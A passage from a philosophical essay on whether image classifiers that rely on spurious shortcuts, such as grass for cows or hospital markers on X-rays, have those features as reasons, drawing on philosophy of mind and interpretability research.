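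Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a more important exception, which is that some alterations fool a network without using any predictive pattern. The researchers made alterations that fooled one network but not others of the same design trained from different random starting points. When they then slightly shifted, rotated or recoloured the altered pictures, the fooled network returned to the right answer about 86% of the time. With ordinary adversarial examples, it kept the wrong answer about 95% of the time. A network trained on pictures with the first kind of alteration did not learn to classify unaltered pictures.

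Crawford and colleagues call these cases adversarial bugs. They are the closest parallel in image classification to the coffee that made the man hoover. The argument that the feature was at least evidence once applies to the grass but not to the altered pixels, which never predicted anything, in training or later.

### Lens flares and emeralds

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks such features need not be either real signal or random noise, and in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) he proposes artifacts as a third category. We can use a lens flare in a photograph to work out where the light came from and how strong it was, but the streak of light was not in the scene. Buckner also describes a forest on a cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance that spreads across the field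 of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura there perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

Even so, something can be a product of the equipment and still be a reason for someone who reasons from it. If Buckner had lost his way and thought "I'm having an aura, so this must be that forest", the aura would have been his reason, and a good one.

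What counts as an artifact also depends on the purpose. Lens flares are usually a nuisance, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in his first *Star Trek* film. And some features that we can't perceive may be real. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that we find drab may be striking to them. Buckner concludes that we cannot dismiss a network's features as artifacts just because we can't make sense of them.

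Buckner connects this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some time *t* or blue after it. Every green emerald found before *t* is also grue, yet everyone expects later emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped us to notice the similarities that helped our ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives us some grounds for trusting our sense of similarity, but doesn't show that other ways of grouping things would fail.

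The cow classifier has no such history, only the training pictures. These support "grass goes with cows" in much the same way as "this shape goes with cows", but with more exceptions. We know that a cow on a beach is still a cow, but we didn't learn it from those 2,000 pictures. If relying on grass is a mistake, the classifier had little means of detecting it.

### What the horse had to gain

Clever Hans is the most natural case for calling a spurious feature a reason. Von Osten rewarded the horse's correct answers with bread and carrots. Pfungst showed that Hans's cue to stop tapping was a slight jerk of the questioner's head. The jerk was an excellent reason to stop, because stopping then would get him fed. It had nothing to do with arithmetic, but nobody had grounds for thinking Hans cared about arithmetic. The audience thought he was answering "What is 3 plus 4?", but the problem he was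 solving so well was more like "When should I stop?"

The head jerk was therefore spurious relative to von Osten's purpose, but not relative to the horse's. On this reading, Hans acted sensibly for a reason of his own rather than reasoning badly about numbers.

The reading is plausible but not certain. Rewards might simply have trained a habit, so that the jerk stopped Hans's foot much as a tap below the knee makes the leg kick. But Pfungst observed that when blinders kept the questioner out of view, Hans tore at his lines to get a look. This counts against the simplest version of the habit explanation, because a link from the jerk to stopping has no effect until the jerk occurs and so doesn't explain why he tried to see it. Looking could be another trained habit, though. It would have helped to know whether Hans lost interest in the questioner once he'd had all the carrots he wanted. If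 he did, the carrots were much more likely to be what he was after.

The obvious candidate for something like this in the classifier is a low error rate, since training in a sense rewards it. But the training procedure calculates the error and uses it to adjust the network's parameters, and the network itself need not pursue a low error rate. Similarly, natural selection presumably gave people a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors reproduce, but people rarely eat sugar in order to reproduce. Once training is over, being right or wrong has no further effect on the classifier. It also doesn't look for grass when a tester covers the lower half of the picture.

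The classifier seems to have no goal that could make the grass a reason for it to *do* something. But reasons for belief don't require a goal. Wet streets are a reason to think that it rained, whatever one's goals are. If the classifier's output "cow" expresses something like a belief, the grass could support that belief without any equivalent of the carrot. Lacking a goal rules out the horse's kind of reason, but not the kind Mike had for believing in his ticket.

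### Taking something to count in favour

There is a stronger case against the classifier. Mike didn't just hear the psychic and end up with a belief. He took the psychic's word as a point in favour of it. Singh makes this a requirement. On his account, a consideration is someone's reason for a belief or action only if two conditions hold:

- The person represents the consideration as a normative reason for it.
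- This representation explains the belief or action in the right way.

He means the first condition to be easy to meet. The person need not have words for "counts in favour", *believe* that the consideration counts in favour, or think that it outweighs everything else. But they must apply some concept of one thing supporting another. By this standard, a network in which grass merely raises the score for "cow" does not have grass as a reason. It would need a representation of grass, a representation of the answer, and something that treats the first as supporting the second. A strong connection between the two representations would not be enough, because it only makes the first lead to the second.

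Singh's example of Leia shows what the condition excludes. Leia believes that God exists because she dreamt that God spoke to her, although she is convinced that a dream is no evidence of this. Singh thinks that either Leia does, on some level, treat the dream as counting in favour of the belief, or the vividness of the dream forced the belief on her and she holds it for no reason. In the second case the dream still explains her belief, just as the coffee helped to explain the hoovering.

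The grass certainly explains the classifier's answer, but if Leia's second case is the right comparison, it isn't the classifier's reason for that answer. We then couldn't call the answer irrational, because on Singh's view only what someone does or believes for a reason can be called irrational.

But the horse may fail the test too, and so may a toddler who reaches for a biscuit. Singh replies that if animals and small children really can act for reasons, then they have the concept of counting in favour. This protects his account from counterexamples but makes it less useful for deciding hard cases. Someone who already thinks that the classifier answers for a reason can likewise credit it with the concept. To use Singh's condition to rule the classifier out conclusively, we'd need a way to tell whether something has the concept without first deciding whether it has reasons.

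### The shoppers and the stockings

People, who certainly have the concept, can also settle on an answer because of something they don't treat as supporting it. The best-known evidence comes from two studies that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977. In what looked like a consumer survey, they asked passers-by in shops which of several articles was of the best quality. In one study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People strongly favoured the article on the far right. With the stockings, they chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost.

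When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried look, as if they had misunderstood the question or thought the interviewer was irrational.

If we take the result at face value, a stocking's position on the table decided the shoppers' answers without being a reason for them, just as grass does for the classifier on the sceptical view. Position was also worse evidence than grass, since it never predicted a stocking's quality.

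But Nisbett and Wilson may have asked about the wrong cause. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) develops an objection that Smith and Miller first made in 1978. People usually look through a row of items from left to right. Suppose each shopper followed the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this one". With identical stockings, that rule always leads to the rightmost pair. The shoppers would then have been right to say that they chose by quality and not by position, which affected only the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare this to a woman who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be silly to say that Thursday had unconsciously influenced her choice. Nisbett and Wilson themselves guessed that a habit of "shopping around" might explain the effect.

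A commentary published with the review by Newell and Shanks adds that the stockings were identical, so people had no good reason for their choice. Asking them for one practically invites them to make it up, and we learn little about choices for which people do have reasons. The commentary compares this to testing colour vision in the dark. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and that only the process is a fair target for introspection.

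The objection about order raises the possibility that grass in the lower half of a picture affects only which region the network weights most heavily, and that the answer then depends on what is in that region. Grass would then be like Thursday, and the model's reason, if it had one, would be something else. We can rule this out for the cow classifier because it still answers "cow" when a tractor replaces the cow on the meadow. Researchers who have only shown that a background shifts a model's answers cannot rule it out so easily.

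### Using a cue and being moved by one

People use some simple rules knowingly. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long defended heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore most of the available information. Someone using one of them, "take the best", checks the cues from most to least reliable and chooses by the first one that favours an option. Another heuristic is to guess that a city you have heard of is larger than one you haven't. Gigerenzer argues that rules like these can be rational when they fit the environment, and the table of likelihood ratios above shows why. Large cities are in the news more often than small ones, so having heard of a city is evidence of its size.

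People who use such rules often know that they do. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 participants. In the main studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. About 40% of people had weighed up all the attributes in the textbook way, and in the studies of homes, around half had used a single attribute. The correlation between reported and actual weights averaged 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices judged the weights less accurately than the participant did, so participants weren't just inferring the weights from their own behaviour.

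Someone who picks homes by size alone uses a rule about as simple as the classifier's, yet most of us would still say that size was their reason. Being able to report it is one sign of this, but probably not the essential one, since Hans couldn't report anything. How the person responds when the cue stops being informative seems to matter more. A person who recognises a village's name only because of a recent plane crash there can see that recognition doesn't indicate size in this case and disregard it, while someone who is merely moved by familiarity will go on feeling that the village must be large.

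Responsiveness of this sort comes in degrees. People sometimes lack it. Luke, another of Singh's characters, goes downstairs yet again in case he forgot to lock the front door on his last check, although he is fully aware that this is a bad reason. Hans would probably have had some, because animals tend to stop responding to a signal that no longer brings food. The cow classifier has none, because its parameters no longer change. A tester could show it a thousand cows on beaches and it would treat the next one exactly as it treated the first. An engineer could retrain it, but the engineer would be the one who noticed that grass was no longer useful.

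This gives a more usable test than Singh's. A system passes if it changes its own reliance on a feature in response to signs that the feature has stopped being evidence. A fixed image classifier fails. A system that keeps learning while in use, or one that can take in a written warning that the backgrounds are random, might pass.

### People take shortcuts too

Defenders of AI models sometimes argue that people use shortcuts too. People judge wine by its price, essays by their handwriting and strangers by their accents, and we still call them reasoners. On this view, it is a double standard to deny that a model reasons just because it relies on grass to identify cows.

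The argument is right that relying on a shortcut doesn't show that a model can't reason, just as judging wine by its price doesn't show that a buyer can't. But we call people reasoners because of what else they can do. The wine buyer can also compare two bottles blind, notice that the cheaper one is better, and feel foolish for having trusted the price. If someone did nothing but respond to price labels, and kept doing so whatever anyone told them, we'd be much less confident that they could reason. The fact that people also use shortcuts removes an objection to calling the model a reasoner, but it isn't evidence that the model is one.

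The argument also confuses being able to reason with having reached a particular answer by reasoning. If position settled some shoppers' choices without any comparison of quality, those choices were not based on a reason that favoured the right-hand pair, even though the shoppers could reason well about other things. Treating models and people alike therefore means asking whether each answer was based on a reason. Some human shortcuts, like choosing a home by its size, are reasons, while others are only influences. The grass is like size in that the classifier's rule operates on it, but it is like a mere influence in that the classifier can't stop relying on it when it no longer helps.

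An argument that a spurious feature is not a reason may also rule out the right feature. Suppose a classifier relies on grass and answers "cow" to an empty meadow. An engineer then trains a second classifier on better pictures, and it relies on the cow's shape and does well on beaches. If the grass was not the first classifier's reason because nothing in the network treated it as supporting an answer, the same may be true of shape in the second. The new training changed which feature affects the output, but it did not obviously make the network treat that feature as supporting an answer. Anyone who denies on these grounds that the first classifier was reasoning should be prepared to say the same of the second when it correctly identifies a cow by the sea.

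## Does the model represent the shortcut, and is that enough?

Changing the grass in a photograph changes the cow classifier's answer, but this doesn't show what happens in between. The classifier may first register that there is grass and then move from that to "cow", or it may have no internal state that is about grass. Representationalists think the difference matters because, on their view, a feature can be a model's reason only if the model represents it and the representation produces the answer because of what it represents.

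### The soprano and the glass

The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated the last part of this condition with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but it plays no part in breaking the glass, because nonsense syllables at the same pitch and volume would also have shattered it.

An internal state can represent something and cause an answer even if what it represents makes no difference to the answer. Suppose the cow classifier has a state that means GRASS (capitals mark what a state represents). Whenever this state is active, it draws so much power that a worn chip overheats and switches the output to "cow". Any other state that drew as much power would have had the same effect. Similarly, the bank records led to the angry juror's verdict only by making her furious.

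It is harder to say when content *does* matter. A network multiplies and adds numbers, and a number has the same effect on the output whatever it means. The same seems true of nerve cells. If content mattered only when a physically identical state with a different meaning would have a different effect, then content would not matter in human thought either.

Dretske's solution was to ask why the state has the effect it has. When a rat learns to press a bar whenever a light comes on, learning connects some state of its brain to the pressing because that state indicates the light. By contrast, the meaning of a soprano's words doesn't explain why high notes came to break glasses.

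The cow classifier does well by this standard. If one of its internal states correlates with grass, training strengthened the link from that state to "cow" because grass correlated with the correct label. If the state had correlated with clouds instead, and clouds had been equally common in pictures with and without cows, the link would have stayed weak. The overheating chip has no such training history. So a shortcut can work through content, provided that the model has a state with content.

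### Testing for a representation

Machine-learning engineers often call any pattern of activity inside a network a representation. Philosophers have stricter requirements, and *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three of the usual ones into experiments. The pattern must carry information about a feature, the system must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the feature. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains these tests with an example from grammar.

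A language model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. A state inside the model may represent the subject as plural. To find out whether the information is there, researchers record the model's internal activity for many sentences and train a probe, a small separate classifier, to tell singular subjects from plural ones using the recordings. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity carries the information.

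Passing this test doesn't show much, because the model may never use the information and features that occur together are hard to tell apart. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICON Decomposition* that such tests also flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome or with one another. For example, if a state is on whenever the picture shows grass, one probe could use it to detect grass perfectly, and another could use it to detect cows in 90% of the training pictures.

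To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers edit its activity so that probes can no longer recover the feature, while disturbing everything else as little as possible. If the model uses the feature, its output should then get worse in the expected way. In one of Harding's examples, a model gives "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1%. If the edit removes information about grammatical number, the two should end up near 50% each. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has damaged something to do with tense.

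*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) reports a similar experiment on real shortcuts, in which actors' names were planted in film reviews so that a name predicted whether the review was favourable. The paper traces the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. These heads pushed the model towards a verdict before it had processed the whole review, and switching them off reduced the effect of the names.

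The possibility of error is the hardest requirement to test. Millière and Buckner describe a frog in which flies, and occasionally bees, trigger a certain nerve state. If the state represents whatever triggers it, it represents FLY-OR-BEE and is never wrong. Most theories avoid this problem by appealing to function. They hold that a state represents what it is *supposed* to respond to, as determined by the process that selected it, which is evolution for the frog and training for a network.

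Once a theory specifies what a state is supposed to represent, researchers can look for misrepresentations. Suppose the model wrongly gives a plural verb to a singular subject. If a probe finds PLURAL in the model's activity, and shifting the activity towards SINGULAR corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject as plural. Millière and Buckner stress that the experiment alone cannot establish what counts as a correct representation.

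Some philosophers would drop the requirement, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) does. The paper notes that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at a task. This poses a problem for Harding's test, which counts a state as misrepresenting something only if correcting it improves the output.

### Grass, cow or neither

Suppose researchers find an internal state in the cow classifier that is on when there is grass and off otherwise. Forcing it on makes the classifier answer "cow", and forcing it off makes it answer "not a cow". The state carries information that the classifier uses, but what the state means is still open. Where the classifier goes wrong depends on that meaning.

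| If the state means | Cow in a meadow | Tractor in a meadow | Cow on a beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASS | The state is true, and a poor step leads to the right answer | The state is true, and a poor step leads to the wrong answer | The state is rightly off, and a poor step leads to the wrong answer |
| COW | The state is true, and the right answer follows | The state is false, and the wrong answer follows from it | The state is wrongly off, and the wrong answer follows from that |
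| Neither | Grass causes the right answer | Grass causes the wrong answer | The lack of grass causes the wrong answer |

If the state means GRASS, the classifier is like the farmhand who concluded from a trampled meadow that cows had been through. It moves from something true to a conclusion that the evidence supports only in some places, though whether that move is an inference is a further question. Grass could be the classifier's reason only if the state means GRASS.

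If the state means COW, the classifier is more like a driver at dusk who mistakes a plastic bag for a dog and brakes. The bag caused the braking, but the driver braked because, as they thought, there was a dog. The step from "dog" to braking was sound. Likewise, the classifier that labels a tractor "cow" answers properly from a false premise. The grass caused its misperception but wasn't its reason for the answer, so the shortcut occurred before anything like reasoning began.

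If the state means neither, there was no true or false premise, and the step could not be correct or incorrect. The classifier still gave the wrong answer by the engineer's standard, but grass affected it only the way coffee affected the man who hoovered at seven in the morning.

### How theories of content choose

On Dretske's theory of information, a state carries the information that something is so only if it has probability 1, given the state and the right background conditions (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). Dretske holds that a state's meaning depends on the information it carried towards the end of learning. The classifier's state was on for 1,000 of the 2,000 training pictures. All 1,000 showed grass but only 900 showed a cow, so the state means GRASS.

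Other theorists hold that a state carries information about anything it makes more likely. On this weaker test, the state carries information about cows too, because it raises the probability of a cow from 50% to 90%. The amounts can be compared in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Half of the training pictures have grass, so the state provides a full bit about grass. It provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about cows, because a 90% chance still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

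The rule that a state represents whatever it carries most information about would favour GRASS. But the state presumably responds to a certain green texture and would also activate for plastic turf, so it may well carry more information about the texture than about grass. Applied consistently, the rule would make every state in the network represent patterns of pixels rather than anything in the world.

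Teleological theories, which appeal to function, disagree about what a state represents. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which in their ponds are mostly flies. Goldstein and Levinstein report Karen Neander's view that the toad's perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving, because its function is to respond to such things. Other philosophers, such as Ruth Millikan, look at what uses the state. Snapping helps a toad only if it gets food, so they would say that the state represents food.

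The same choice arises for the classifier. Its state represents grass if we go by what the state's function was to respond to, and a cow if we go by what had to be present for the output "cow" to reduce the training error. The two approaches also treat the tractor differently. Harding notes that theorists like Neander usually deny that a system misrepresents anything when it works as it always has but its environment is uncooperative.

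The 100 training pictures of meadows without cows show that the state was a poor cow detector, but that may not settle whether it represents cows. Most people would still say that a smoke alarm signals fire, even if it goes off whenever someone makes toast. The classifier could also have memorised those 100 pictures without any change to the state's function.

If every cow had stood on grass and no other picture had shown grass, training could not have distinguished the two features. Harding allows that when features are correlated in the training data, and no edit can change the information about one without affecting the other, it may be indeterminate which one the network represents, in the sense that there is no fact for better tools to discover.

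Pictures that separate the features, such as cows on beaches and meadows without cows, can show what switches the state on. A probe for grass will still work on these pictures, while a probe for cows that relies on the same state will fail. But we would see the same failures if the COW reading were correct, and they would then be errors. So the swaps can identify the cause of the answer, but they can't by themselves settle whether the classifier has a true thought about grass or a false one about cows.

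Labeling the features found in real networks raises similar doubts. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced the features that a common type of image network uses for seven categories known to have spurious correlates, then switched off one spurious feature per category. The feature was eucalyptus for koalas and a bird feeder for hummingbirds, but it was labeled "tennis court/player" for rackets and "house/river" for gondolas. The slashes may only be shorthand, but they may also be the most accurate description available, as with FLY-OR-BEE.

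### Hospitals and lettering

The best-known medical shortcut comes from chest X-rays, from which a network can extract a lot of information that nobody meant it to use. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several American hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with roughly 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both sets ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 82% of the time on X-rays from Indiana.

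Zech and colleagues also found that networks could identify which of the two systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. Information about the hospital would have helped a great deal with the ranking, even without any information about the lungs. The networks' accuracy is strong evidence that the hospital information was available, and the drop in Indiana suggests that the pneumonia network used it. But the researchers didn't isolate and edit a state for HOSPITAL, so it's unclear whether the network had one. It may just have had many small responses to markers, contrast and cropping that happened to add up.

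In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked further inside models that learn from large collections of pictures without labels for any particular task. Other people then build on these models. One of them, PubMedCLIP, had learned to match medical images with their captions. The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of it to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All the X-rays with COVID-19 came from one online collection, and most of those without it came from the NIH.

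The classifier scored 88.6% on a balanced test. It got every NIH picture right, but none of those showed COVID-19, so recognising the source would have been enough. In the online collection, it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 test pictures that didn't show it (40%). The sample is small, but the result fits what the researchers saw when they checked which parts of two X-rays led PubMedCLIP to treat them as similar. For pairs with COVID-19, those parts were the lettering added to both images.

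Kauffmann and colleagues used pictures of trucks to test whether a model relied on the lettering. Pictures of garbage trucks often had a logo in the lower left corner, and the general-purpose model CLIP relied on it. When the researchers put the logo on every truck picture, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the responses to text from an early stage of the model, accuracy was 85.2% without the logos and 85.0% with them. Two other models had not used the logo, and their accuracy hardly changed.

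Training history also makes the content less uncertain in the lettering case. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and the words in a picture help with that task because they are words. Its state for lettering therefore had a function before anyone applied it to trucks or COVID-19, and it performed that function correctly on the X-rays. The poor step came later, when someone else's classifier treated lettering as a sign of disease. A follower of Millikan could reply that the state acquired a new meaning once the new classifier used it, but this reply is less persuasive here than with grass because the state itself didn't change.

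Another of their systems comes close to using a shortcut without representing it. It inspects manufactured goods by comparing each photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of flawless items and adding up the differences. Most of the total came from the defects, but a noticeable part came from fine-grained noise in the background. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, which smoothed out this noise, the share of defects that the system missed rose from 4% to 26%. No part of the system specifically detected the noise, which had raised the scores only by being added to the same sum as the defects.

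### Patches on the skin

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) looked for spurious features neuron by neuron in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*. One task was to distinguish malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign training photographs included a coloured calibration patch, but none of the malignant ones did. For the test, the researchers inserted patches into malignant photographs. A standard network classified 57% of the malignant lesions correctly without a patch and 37% with one.

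For each neuron just before the output, they made a heatmap of the region it responded to and measured how much of that region lay on the patch. The average share ranged from 0 to 0.8 across neurons. Neurons with the highest shares consistently responded to the patch, those with the lowest responded to the lesion, and those in the middle switched between the two from picture to picture. A heatmap shows where a neuron responds but doesn't identify the feature that triggers it, so a high share doesn't establish that the neuron means PATCH. It could be responding to a bright colour or a sharp edge.

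Disconnecting every neuron with a share above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch only from 37% to 40%, so the shortcut probably didn't depend on a few neurons alone. After whole groups of connections that responded to patches were removed, the patch made little difference to the answer, but accuracy on malignant lesions *without* a patch fell from 57% to 49%. Those connections had evidently carried information about the disease too. In another type of network, the vision transformer, the researchers found no clear patch neurons.

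Two other repairs are more relevant to the question of content. One left the neurons unchanged and retrained only the last step, from neurons to answer, on balanced data. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 37% to 71%, but the average share of the neurons' attention on the patch hardly changed (0.40 before and 0.39 after). The other pruned connections throughout the network, which reduced that share to 0.18 and raised accuracy to 73%.

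If the network's states had meant PATCH, the fault would have been in the step from the states to the answer, and we would expect the first repair to work. If they had meant BENIGN, the fault would have been in the states themselves, and we would expect the second to work. Both repairs worked about equally well, so we can't determine the content from which repair succeeds. This doesn't prove that the content was indeterminate, since one can often fix a bad argument by changing either a premise or the conclusion drawn from it. Le and colleagues also found mixtures of spurious and target features in so many places that a single label like PATCH or BENIGN may not fit most of the states involved.

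### From representation to belief

Even if a network has a state that means GRASS, and that state leads to "cow" because of what it means, grass may not be the network's reason. On most accounts, a motivating reason is something the agent knows or believes, and representing something isn't the same as believing it. Someone who imagines a burglar downstairs represents a burglar without believing there is one.

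Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions in 2024 for counting an internal state of a language model as something like a belief. Millière and Buckner summarise them as follows:

- **Accuracy:** the state tracks the truth.
- **Coherence:** it is consistent with the model's other states of this kind.
- **Uniformity:** one method of decoding it works across different subjects.
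- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

The grass state meets the use criterion. It also meets the accuracy criterion if it means GRASS, but if it means COW, it is accurate only where grass and cows occur together. Coherence and uniformity hardly apply to it. A belief that there is grass should fit with beliefs that there are plants and that the ground isn't sand, but the classifier has no other beliefs for the state to agree or conflict with, so it passes only trivially.

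Language models have many more states that could cohere, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had learned from. They had apparently learned a feature that only correlated with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence like those on Wikipedia. A probe is itself a trained classifier, so a probe used to look for shortcuts can also learn one.

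Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have internal representations, but not that they have beliefs. Their main example is a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%, and when researchers edited that activity, the model's next moves changed to match the edited board. The model also seems to rely on many local rules of thumb, so finding a good representation of the target feature doesn't rule out that the model also uses shortcuts.

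They leave open whether language models have beliefs, mainly because beliefs have to guide behaviour in a stable way, and a small change in wording can make a language model behave very differently. Some philosophers, though, would ascribe beliefs based on behaviour alone. They also admit that even robot vacuum cleaners meet some of the conditions for representation to some degree. That should make us cautious about the classifier, which may be closer to the vacuum cleaner than to a chatbot.

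Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a further argument, by the philosopher Grace Helton, that would rule out the classifier having beliefs. Helton holds that you believe something only if you ought to give it up when you have strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do something only if you can. A classifier with fixed parameters can't revise anything, so on this view it has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that language models do adjust to what they read within a conversation, even though their parameters stay the same. The reply seems right, but it doesn't apply to the classifier, which has no conversation to adjust to.

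Helton's argument is strongest against the link from grass to "cow", which never changes. The grass state does respond minimally to evidence, because it turns off when the grass is gone. So someone could say that the classifier is sensitive to evidence about grass but not to evidence about what grass indicates, which is less than belief but more than the coffee could do.

### A state of a part and a state of the whole

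Our eyes receive slightly different images, and the visual system uses the differences to work out how far away things are. It plausibly represents these differences, and the representation has its effects because of its content. But nobody reaches for a cup *for the reason that* its two images are slightly offset, and most people don't know that they are. The representation belongs to a part of the person, and the person can use only its result, that the cup is within reach, as a reason.

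Harding restricts the three criteria to representations of this kind, which belong to components and not to the whole system. Every experiment on neurons, attention heads and layers described above has the same limit. At best, each shows that a part of the model represents lettering or patches, and a further argument is needed to reach a conclusion about the *model's* reason.

The cow classifier's simplicity seems to count against saying that the whole system represents grass. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that states like those in early vision differ from beliefs partly because they are cut off from most of our other thinking. A belief that there is grass can lead someone to take off their shoes, expect hay fever or look for a lawnmower. A state in early vision that represents the offset between two images leads only to a judgment of depth, and the classifier's grass state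 leads only to "cow". One might object that the distinction between part and whole doesn't apply to the classifier. It has one state and one output, so what the part represents is all that the whole could represent. But the grass state's isolation still makes it resemble the early stages of vision, even though there are no later stages for it to be isolated from.

A model that handles both pictures and language is a better candidate for reasoning from a shortcut. It may be able to describe the grass in a picture, say whether it needs mowing and explain why cows are often found on it. If it also labels a tractor in a meadow "cow", it may have believed there was grass and taken that as its reason.

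That would be too quick, because the model could have two states that respond to grass. One might feed its descriptions and other outputs about the scene, while the other pushes it towards "cow" before the rest of the picture has any effect, much as the attention heads for actors' names did with film reviews. The model would then represent grass in a way that might amount to belief, but that belief would play no part in producing the label. Researchers could check this by editing the state that produces the label and then asking the model what is on the ground. If it still describes the grass correctly, the description came from a different state.

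## Is the step from shortcut to answer an inference or an association?

Suppose the cow classifier has a state that means GRASS, and the state produces the answer "cow" because of what it means. The state may still not be a premise from which the classifier infers the answer. Even in people, whose thoughts certainly have content, one thought can bring on another without supporting it.

### The depressive

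In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) imagines a habitual depressive. Whenever this man thinks he is having so much fun, he goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first judgment causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first.

A direct causal route is not enough to make a step an inference. The usual examples of deviance, such as Sylvia and the spilt tea, involve roundabout routes, which suggests that a more direct route would be an inference. But the depressive's route is as direct as it could be, and it still isn't one. Likewise, the classifier's link from grass to "cow" doesn't become an inference by being short.

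The comparison isn't perfect, because having fun is no evidence of suffering, whereas grass made a cow 90% likely in the training pictures. But a thought can trigger another by association even when the first supports the second. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe someone who eats a banana every morning and spends the evenings looking forward to it. After a while, the thought of eating a banana tomorrow automatically brings up the thought of eating something yellow. The link formed because bananas are yellow, but once it exists, the first thought brings up the second without relying on logic. The link from grass to "cow" could be of the same kind.

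### Taking one thing to support another

Boghossian thinks the depressive has no view about whether one thought supports another. On his account, inferring requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition. It resembles Singh's requirement that a person represent a consideration as counting in favour of a belief, but it concerns the step from premises to conclusion as well as the reason.

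His main argument is that reasoning is something we do, with the aim of working out what follows from what we believe. He adds that the condition explains two puzzling facts. The first is that if someone points out that an inference's premises make its conclusion likely but not certain, a mathematician should be troubled but a scientist need not be, because they took the premises to bear on the conclusion in different ways. The second is that nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic, although it follows from them, because nobody can see that it follows without the proof.

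A classifier's confidence score isn't a form of taking, because a degree of confidence in a conclusion isn't a view about what supports it. A score of 0.9 might look like a judgment that grass is strong evidence but not proof. But the depressive could also be 90% certain about the suffering, and the thought would still be an association.

It is hard to say what taking premises to support a conclusion involves. If it is a belief about premises and conclusions, it seems too sophisticated for a child playing hide-and-seek, who sees a friend's bicycle against a tree and reasons that the friend must be hiding somewhere else. If it is a further premise, the thinker needs another belief, that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895. Boghossian ends up treating rule-following as something we can't analyse further, which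 leaves little to look for inside a machine.

He also restricts his account to reasoning that is conscious, voluntary and done by the whole person. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, defends a similar restriction with the example of reading faces. People judge one another's emotions from cues they don't know they are using. Someone who misreads a face suffers something like a perceptual illusion, and we wouldn't call them hasty or irresponsible, as we might if they had reasoned badly. By this standard, when the classifier labels a tractor "cow", its error is an illusion rather than bad reasoning, even if its internal state correctly represents grass.

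Other philosophers would drop or weaken the taking condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that the condition rules out explaining inference by processes below the level of the person, but concludes that it should be dropped. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* holds that inference requires only the right kind of causal dependence between the person's representations of the premises and the conclusion, and uses the example of a tennis player who has no time to run through premises one by one. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, keeps a notion of taking, but an unreflective one that could apply to animals.

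The word "right" in "the right kind of causal dependence" brings back the problem of deviance. Boghossian admits that his account has the same problem, because the taking must also cause the conclusion in the right way. *Inferring as a way of knowing* (2021) deals with it by allowing two kinds of inference. Either some beliefs cause another in a way that could produce knowledge, or they cause it deviantly and this leads the thinker to believe, mistakenly, that they caused it rationally. So the angry juror might have inferred her verdict after all, if her fury also convinced her that she had reasoned her way to it from the bank records. The classifier has no beliefs about what caused its answer, so it could make only the first kind of inference. But its rule seems poorly suited to producing knowledge, since it is wrong one time in ten even on the training pictures.

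### Rules that ignore the subject matter

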